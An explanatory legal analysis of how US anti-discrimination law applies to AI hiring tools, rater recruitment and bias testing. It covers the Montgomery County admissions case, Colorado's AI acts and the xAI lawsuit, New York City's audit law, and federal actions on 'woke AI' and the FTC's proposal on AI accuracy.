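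In *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), the Supreme Court will decide a narrow question, whether someone who challenges a neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory has to prove that the group the policy allegedly targeted "suffered an aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool". The parents' brief is due on December 10, 2026, and the county's on January 19, 2027.

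The case is about intentional discrimination under the Constitution, despite the words "disparate impact". The ruling won't settle whether a rater can sue under Title VII over a test with unequal pass rates, a claim that doesn't require proof of discriminatory purpose. A win for the parents also wouldn't prove that the county discriminated. The trial judge thought the parents hadn't plausibly connected the lottery to a racial purpose, and the Fourth Circuit never ruled on that point.

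### Whether a racial aim makes a neutral rule unlawful

The deeper dispute is about which purposes count as discriminatory. The law professor Ilya Somin thinks a rule that officials adopt to reduce one group's numbers deserves deep suspicion, even if its wording is neutral. In *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students* (2026), he argues that the Fourth Circuit's approach would permit many kinds of deliberate discrimination, as long as the targeted group kept doing well enough. He discloses that his wife was one of the lawyers who challenged the Virginia policy.

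His objection to the Fourth Circuit's test is hard to answer. Suppose a university's staff write that they want fewer Asian American raters and pick a rule for that reason. It would be odd if the rule became lawful merely because Asian Americans scored so well that they still won more than their share of places. An Asian American who lost her place because of the rule is no better off because others of her race kept theirs.

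Other scholars, including Deborah Hellman in *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* (2024), defend neutral rules that aim at diversity. One argument for these rules starts from the wording of *Feeney*, under which courts consider whether officials acted because of a rule's adverse effects on a group. On this reading, a university that advertises in new places because it wants more Black raters doesn't want fewer White ones, even though some White applicants will lose out if more people compete. Hardiman reads the test more broadly, to cover a rule that officials adopt partly for its benefits to a group. He sees little difference between helping one group and harming another when they compete for a fixed number of places.

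The Supreme Court's cases give the defenders some support. For decades the Court told governments to try race-neutral methods before using race openly, and that advice makes little sense if having a racial goal is unlawful. In a 2007 case about school assignments, Justice Kennedy, who cast the deciding vote, wrote that officials could choose sites for new schools and draw attendance zones with racial demographics in mind. But in *SFFA* the Court also said that universities can't do indirectly what they can't do directly, and it didn't explain how that rule fits with the earlier opinions.

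Sonja Starr, in *The Magnet-School Wars and the Future of Colorblindness* (2024), warns that a ban on racial aims would reach far beyond schools. Suppose a city learns that Black children have more lead in their blood and decides to replace its oldest pipes first. The rule selects pipes by age and benefits everyone on an affected street, but officials adopted it partly to close a racial gap. If every such aim triggered strict scrutiny, the city might be legally safer not looking at the figures at all. A laboratory would have the same perverse incentive not to check whether its screening test wrongly rejects Black applicants.

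A reasonable line would separate removing a barrier from choosing a rule for the racial mix it produces. Replacing bad test questions or advertising where nobody had advertised before leaves every applicant free to compete, while reserving places by postal code does not. The Court might not draw the line there, and it can answer the question it agreed to hear without drawing one.

### Federal guidance and the Illinois ban

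The Justice Department's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (Office of the Attorney General, July 2025) treats a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy if an organisation chooses it because it correlates with race or sex, or uses it to help or harm people on the basis of race or sex. Its examples include requirements for "lived experience", essays about overcoming obstacles, and recruitment in places or institutions chosen mainly for their racial makeup. It adds that "intent to influence demographic representation risks violating federal law".

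Under the guidance, even advertising for raters at historically Black colleges could be unlawful if the laboratory chose the colleges mainly for their students' race. This is stricter than the employment cases Kim relies on, which allowed employers to advertise widely to attract more diverse applicants. The guidance is also hard to reconcile with Chief Justice Roberts's permission for essays about race, unless assessors use the essays to favour a racial group.

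The Office of the Attorney General wrote its guidance mainly for organisations that take federal money, which can lose their grants, but also told private employers to review it. The guidance describes its recommended practices as non-binding, and courts can disagree with its reading of the law. Some of the advice is useful whatever the courts decide. The guidance recommends requiring specific skills, such as language proficiency, instead of vague ones like cultural competence, and writing down a legitimate reason for any criterion that might correlate with race.

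It also calls for organisations to check whether neutral criteria act as proxies for race or sex before using them. A vendor can't easily do that without some information about applicants' race, which it could collect in a small pilot like the one for a new entry test.

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has specifically forbidden employers to use postal codes as a proxy for protected groups when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. A vendor that used AI to rank applicants for jobs as employed raters, and gave extra points for mostly Black postal codes, would be at legal risk even if it wanted to help Black applicants. The rule covers employment, so it may not protect freelancers. It also doesn't ban every use of an address. For example, an employer can still check that an applicant lives in Illinois.

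### A dialect test and a list of postal codes

Two projects at the same laboratory most clearly show the difference between a criterion that suits the task and one chosen for the racial mix of raters it produces.

In the first, the laboratory wants to know whether its chatbot understands messages in Black vernacular English. It asks every applicant to explain what 20 such messages mean, and speakers of the dialect check the answer key. Seventy of the 100 Black applicants pass, as do 60 of the 300 others. The resulting panel of 130 is 54 percent Black, although nobody considered race when choosing it.

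A White applicant who failed the laboratory's test would struggle to prove a racial purpose. The laboratory set the test because people who misunderstand a message can't judge the reply, and it would have used the same test if most of those who passed had been White. It knew that Black applicants would probably do better, but under *Feeney* that knowledge alone doesn't prove a racial purpose.

If the raters are employees, the vendor should also prepare for a disparate impact claim. Other applicants passed the test at less than a third of the rate of Black applicants (20 percent versus 70 percent), so the vendor would need evidence that the test predicts good ratings. It might also have to explain why a short training course wouldn't work just as well.

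In the second project, the laboratory wants a general panel to compare everyday answers. An analyst tries different sets of postal codes and emails her manager that one set of six would bring the panel to 120 Black raters. The vendor then reserves 143 places for people who live in those areas. The everyday answers have nothing to do with those neighbourhoods, and the email shows that the analyst picked them to reach that number of Black raters. The laboratory couldn't plausibly claim that it would have picked the same six areas regardless of race.

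An address can be a good criterion in a different project, such as one testing advice about floods in the Mississippi Delta, because people who live there know which roads flood and which shelters open. Many of them are Black, but the laboratory would want them for that knowledge. If its staff saw that the first recruits were mostly White and moved the study to another county without changing the questions about the Delta, a rejected applicant would have good evidence that knowledge of the floods wasn't the real reason for selecting raters by address.

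## Running bias evaluations and acting on the results

Testing whether a finished model treats groups differently is rarely unlawful. The legal risk comes mainly from what the company does after the test, and it is greater when the company changes outcomes for particular people than when it changes the model for everyone. New York City and California encourage companies to run such tests, but federal officials argue that some of the resulting corrections are themselves discrimination or deception.

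### Measuring, correcting and reversing decisions

Suppose the laboratory sells a service that reads CVs and recommends people for interviews, and an employer has used it to reject 400 applicants. The laboratory then finds that the service recommends the same CV more often with a typically White name than with a typically Black one.

The laboratory makes no decision about any person when it measures that gap. If it then retrains the model so that names no longer affect its output, the same new model assesses everyone who applies afterwards.

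Reconsidering the 400 rejected applicants is more delicate. The employer could run all their CVs through the corrected model and interview whoever now passes, without considering anyone's race. If it interviewed only the Black applicants, it would be choosing by race, and *Ricci* would require strong evidence that it would be liable if it didn't. It could also rerun each CV through the old model under a different name and reconsider everyone whose result changes. Some of those people might be White, because a model can err in both directions. This remedy is easier to defend than adding points for a whole group, because it is limited to people whose race seems to have changed their result.

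### Tests on invented people

In a counterfactual test, evaluators give a model two inputs that differ only in a detail that signals a demographic group. When the inputs describe invented job applicants, no real person loses a job. Title VII protects individuals and Section 1981 protects people trying to make a contract, so neither law protects an invented applicant.

The laboratory could write 1,000 CVs and submit each one under both kinds of name. If the service recommends 420 under White names and 380 under Black names, the gap is 4 percentage points. The strength of this evidence depends on how many results changed. If 60 CVs passed only under the White name and 20 only under the Black name, the gap in standard errors is:

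(60 − 20) / √(60 + 20) = 4.5

If 220 CVs passed only under the White name and 180 only under the Black name, the gap is still 4 points but only 2 standard errors from zero. The service's recommendation would also differ between the two names for 400 of the 1,000 CVs. In that case, the laboratory should submit some CVs twice under the same name to see how often the result changes by chance.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether to interview candidates whose names signalled race and sex. In simpler tests, telling a model not to discriminate had seemed enough to prevent bias. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the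 top 10 percent, the models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that a model can pass a simple test and still be biased in the setting where employers use it.

In models whose internal workings they could edit, the researchers also found the patterns of activity that tracked race and sex and set them to the same neutral value for every candidate. This usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. A correction like this is relatively easy to defend in court because it makes decisions depend less on race. The image classifiers that Lohaus and colleagues studied did the opposite, learning to recognise people's sex in order to equalise results.

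A model can ignore names and still disadvantage a group. If it marks down anyone with a break in employment, it may disadvantage women who stopped work to raise children, whatever name is on the CV. A name can also suggest age or social class, so a difference in results between two lists of names may not be due to race alone.

### Audits of real users

To measure outcomes for real applicants or users, evaluators need to know or estimate each person's demographic group, which is subject to privacy rules and prone to error. They also have to account for other differences between the groups. Suppose half of the applicants for one job and a tenth of the applicants for another get interviews, with men and women interviewed at the same rate within each job. If 800 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, 42 percent of the men and 18 percent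 of the women will get interviews, a 24-point gap that comes entirely from where people applied.

An audit of past decisions treats nobody differently, but a live experiment can be legally riskier. If a laboratory gave Black users one version of its chatbot and White users another, it would be treating customers differently by race, even if the purpose was research. It could instead assign the versions to all users at random and then compare the results by race.

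### The risk of looking

A company that tests its model for bias may create evidence against itself, because lawyers for a rejected applicant can demand the results. If the company found a large gap and ignored it, the lawyers could use the report to establish the disparity in a disparate impact claim. If they also had evidence of intent, the report might support punitive damages by suggesting that the company was recklessly indifferent to people's rights.

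Avoiding a bias evaluation only delays the problem, because applicants can seek the employer's records and measure the gap themselves. By then the model will have rejected more people. If a fault wrongly excludes 30 people a week, an employer that waits a year to test for it will have excluded 1,560.

Lawyers often advise companies to run bias tests under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. A related rule protects material that a company prepares for litigation. The June 2026 ruling that let Workday withhold its bias-testing data shows that privilege can work. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, such as who applied and who got an interview, and it may not cover tests that engineers run routinely to improve a product. A company that relies on good results in court will usually have to hand over the bad ones too.

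Privilege can also harm the people the test is meant to protect. If only the lawyers see the full results, the engineers may not learn what to fix, and employers that buy the model may not learn when to avoid it.

Congress has given lenders a limited privilege for self-tests under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and, for home loans, the Fair Housing Act. Title VII contains no similar privilege. In 1990 the Supreme Court refused to create a privilege for universities' peer reviews in discrimination cases. Some lower courts have recognised a privilege for "self-critical analysis", but others have rejected it, so a developer can't count on it.

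### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Black and colleagues argue that developers should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models, because they can usually build many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose two models each predict job performance correctly for 80 percent of applicants. The first recommends 40 percent of White applicants and 28 percent of Black applicants, while the second recommends 39 and 34 percent. An employer that uses the first model excludes Black applicants more often than it needs to. A rejected applicant could raise this at the third stage of an impact claim, but she would have to know that the second model was possible, and the developer is much better placed to find it.

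The policy argument is persuasive because searching for an alternative usually costs a developer little compared with building the model. The text of Title VII supports the argument less clearly, because an applicant has to show that the employer refused to adopt the alternative, and an employer that never looked for one can argue that it did not refuse one.

People can also disagree about whether two models are equally good. From 2020 to 2024 the law firm Relman Colfax monitored the online lender Upstart under an agreement with civil rights groups. The firm identified models with smaller racial gaps in approvals, but it and Upstart could not agree on whether those models performed well enough.

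A search can also produce improvements that aren't real. Suppose a developer tests 20 models that each have a true gap of 6 points, and measures each one independently with a standard error of 2 points. The smallest measured gap will average about 2.3 points. The developer would need to measure that model again on new data before claiming to have reduced the disparity.

The main legal objection is that a developer who picks the second model because more Black applicants pass is choosing based on race. Some White applicants who would have passed under the first model will fail. Supporters of the choice answer that no applicant has a result to lose yet, unlike the firefighters in *Ricci*.

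This answer is good but incomplete, because a company can discriminate by adopting a neutral rule for a racial purpose, even if it does so before anyone applies. Much depends on how the developer searches for a model. A developer that removes an input because it does not predict performance has a sound reason that applies to every applicant. One that builds 500 models and keeps whichever comes closest to equal pass rates looks much more like an employer balancing by race. The Supreme Court has not decided whether either approach is lawful.

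### Laws that require or reward testing

| Law | Testing | If the test finds a gap |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An independent audit within the past year | The employer publishes the figures, and there is no pass mark |
| California's employment rules | Optional | The results and the employer's response can be evidence in court |
| Colorado's SB 24-205 (repealed before it took effect) | Regular impact assessments for high-risk systems | A duty of reasonable care, and reports to the attorney general |
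| Colorado's SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | No general requirement to test for bias | Developers tell their customers about known risks |

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It applies to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. An auditor compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, by sex, by race and by both together. The combined categories can reveal a disparity that doesn't appear when sex and race are examined separately. If a tool selects 50 percent of White men and Black women but 30 percent of White women and Black men, and the four groups are the same size, it selects 40 percent of each race and each sex. Yet the selection rate for White women and Black men is only 0.6 times that of the other two groups.

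Compliance with the law seems to be poor. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found only 18 published audits among 391 employers. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is important enough to be covered. But in December 2025 the state comptroller's office reported that its auditors had found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance among 32 companies, where the city agency's review had found one.

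California lets employers decide whether to test for bias. Since October 2025, its employment discrimination rules have treated evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant when an applicant sues over an automated system. Courts can consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. This gives employers a reason to test, but a careless test or an ignored result can count against them. This approach handles the dilemma better than New York's because an employer that finds and fixes a problem gets some credit.

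Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, would have gone further. It required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact. The definition excluded the use of AI for self-testing to find or prevent discrimination, and for expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

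A panel of raters is arguably a pool of participants, so the second exclusion was unusually relevant to the laboratory's problem. The laboratory could have used an AI system to find new places to advertise for Black raters without breaking the Colorado act. The exclusion was much less likely to cover a system that reserved 120 places for them and turned other people away, since that wouldn't expand the pool. Section 1981 would have applied in either case.

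### xAI's suit against Colorado

SB 24-205 never took effect. Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser had both expressed reservations about it (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026), but legislators had only postponed it to June 30, 2026. On April 9, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court to block it.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, based on free speech, equal protection, due process and the limits on state power over interstate commerce. In its complaint, xAI (2026) argued that Colorado wanted to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems" and that the law forced developers to give up objective truth-seeking and adopt the state's opinions on subjects such as racial justice.

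The speech argument is strongest for a chatbot's essay about racial justice. But SB 24-205 mainly covered systems that help make decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. A score that ranks loan applicants is much less like an opinion than an essay is. Anti-discrimination laws have long affected what businesses say as part of regulating what they do. The Supreme Court observed in 2006 that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only".

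On April 24 the federal government joined the case on xAI's side, with the court's permission and no objection from Colorado. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated equal protection because it compelled discrimination by making companies prevent unintentional disparities, and authorised discrimination through the exclusion for diversity.

The first claim uses the same reasoning as the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on Title VII, which is that fear of liability pushes companies to balance by race. The government wrote in its complaint that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

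Colorado had a good reply, because the act covered only unlawful differences and required reasonable care rather than equal results. A company that followed the act's risk-management procedures would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, whatever its pass rates, so it would have had less reason to balance its results by race.

The second claim is harder to answer. Colorado could say that it had only declined to impose a new state penalty, that federal law still banned racial preferences, and that a company can widen a pool without excluding anyone. But in a 1967 case about a California measure that protected landlords' right to discriminate, the Supreme Court held that a state can violate equal protection by encouraging private discrimination. A state that bans discrimination by AI in general, then excuses it when the aim is diversity, may be giving people unequal protection depending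 on their race. If a court agreed, it could have struck down the exclusion and kept the rest of the act.

Colorado never had to make these arguments in court. On April 27 a magistrate judge granted a joint request to pause the case and halt enforcement while legislators worked on a replacement law.

### Colorado's replacement law

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that it had broad support from both parties. The new act drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the compulsory risk-management programmes, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The 2024 law's exclusion for diversity was part of its definition of algorithmic discrimination, a term the new act doesn't define.

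The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) deals mostly with disclosure and review. It applies when an automated system materially influences a decision about matters such as employment, lending, housing or health care. The developer must describe the system's intended uses, the categories of data used to train it and its known limitations. The employer or other business using the system must give notice beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. That person can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision.

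The act requires developers to disclose known risks, so a developer that finds that its CV service marks down disabled applicants may have to tell its customers. Customers benefit from that information, but the act gives developers little incentive to test, because a developer that never tests has less to disclose.

It will also do little for raters. The employment provisions apply only where the work creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so a vendor that uses AI to screen freelance raters is probably outside them. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a person who thinks a system discriminated against her has to sue under other laws, though the new act may affect who pays if she wins. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the act voids contract terms that would make one company cover another's liability for discrimination, so a developer can't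 use its contract with an employer to pass on the cost of its own discriminatory acts.

Makers of general chatbots can avoid most of these rules. The act excludes technology that answers questions in ordinary language if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. xAI could probably qualify Grok for this exclusion by adopting such a policy and marketing Grok consistently with it. Doing so would make it harder for xAI to show that the new act injures the company.

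California has a second set of rules, under its privacy law, that also takes effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's act. California's privacy rules cover a system only if it makes a significant decision without real human involvement, while Colorado's act also covers systems that guide or assist a human. But California generally lets people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human, except when a hiring tool only assesses ability to do the job and works without unlawful discrimination. An employer that wants to use this exception has a strong reason to test its tool for discrimination.

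As of mid-November 2026, the docket in the Colorado case showed no ruling on xAI's claims. The company must ask for an injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. Until 14 days after the court decides that request, the April order protects violations of the old law or its replacement from enforcement and investigation. The order's wording isn't limited to xAI. If the state adopted its rules on December 20, xAI would have until January 17 to file, and another company that broke the new act on January 5 would apparently be protected from the attorney general too.

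Businesses don't seem willing to rely on this. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to delay compliance for at least 12 months after the final rules. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The request makes sense, because the protection in the court's order could disappear if xAI dropped its case. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* still gives January 1 as the act's effective date.

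### The order on "woke AI"

The federal government also uses its purchases to influence how developers correct their models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directing agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must be truthful when people ask for facts, and it must be ideologically neutral, which means developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it criticizes an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

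In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. A vendor that breaks them and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

The order doesn't forbid bias evaluations, and a developer could use a counterfactual test to show that its model is neutral. If the model recommends the same CV whatever name is on it, it has not favoured any race. The order is a greater threat to corrections that aim for particular proportions, such as training an image generator to show equal numbers of men and women when asked for a picture of a nurse. Weighting raters by race is harder to classify, because it could look like building an ideology into the model or like an ordinary adjustment for a sample that left people out.

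The government has more freedom to choose what it wants as a buyer than as a regulator. Its legal position would be weaker if it used its contracts to control the models that a company sells to everyone else. But a developer may prefer to train one model for all its customers, so the order can influence chatbots that no agency buys.

### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

In December 2025 Trump also told the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC released a proposed answer on July 1, 2026, and voted 2–0 to seek comments on it (FTC, 2026). The proposal is separate from the agency's August statement on disparate impact, which covered a different part of its powers.

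Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces part of the FTC's proposed statement. The FTC reasons that consumers expect an AI system to be accurate and objective, so a company that secretly steers the system towards some other goal may deceive them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The FTC gives Colorado's revised act as an example.

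The proposal doesn't directly ban steering. A company may be able to avoid deception by truthfully telling people what its model is designed to do. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), these disclosures would have to be repeated, clear and conspicuous.

If a company sold a CV service as a pure prediction of job performance but secretly added five points for one race, it would mislead the employers who bought it and put them at risk of a discrimination claim without their knowledge.

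Deciding what counts as accurate is difficult. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that the FTC misunderstands both the term "accurate" and how developers build AI systems. For example, the raters who produce preference data reward answers for their tone, length and caution as well as their truth, so every model trained on their choices has been steered in some way. Some questions, such as whether a joke is offensive, may also have no accurate answer to steer away from.

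Even where there is a right answer, the records may not contain it. Suppose 50 of 100 Black employees did their jobs well, but biased supervisors gave good ratings to only 40 of those 50 and to nobody else. A model that reproduces the ratings perfectly is 100 percent accurate by the company's records and 90 percent accurate about actual performance. If the developer corrects the bias completely, the model becomes 100 percent accurate about performance and 90 percent accurate by the records. Anyone checking the new model only against the old ratings would conclude that the developer had suppressed accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* similarly objects that the FTC wrongly treats any attempt to remove bias as ideological and less accurate.

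The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the FTC would become the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment, and that vague rules would let officials informally pressure developers. This objection is strongest for contested political questions. The government has more authority to police false claims about a product, such as a promise that a hiring tool ignores race.

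EFF also denies that the FTC can override state AI laws that Congress has not overridden. The agency says that federal regulation overrides Colorado's law to the extent that the two conflict. But such a conflict is hard to find, because the FTC's own exception for disclosure would let a company obey the state law if it told its users that it was doing so. The Colorado example is also out of date, because in May the state dropped the duty to prevent disparities and replaced it mainly with requirements for notices, records and human review.

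The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Comments closed on July 31, and the agency doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since. The law firm BCLP (2026) says policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance, so even a final version would mainly show which cases the FTC wanted to bring. A court would still have to decide whether a particular company had misled its customers.

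A laboratory that corrects its CV service can reduce this risk by describing the change precisely. It could tell employers that it tested 1,000 invented CVs under different names, found a 4-point gap and edited the model to reduce the effect of names. That statement would be hard to attack as deceptive if it were true. But a rejected applicant's lawyers could also read it, and would want to know how long the gap had existed before the test.
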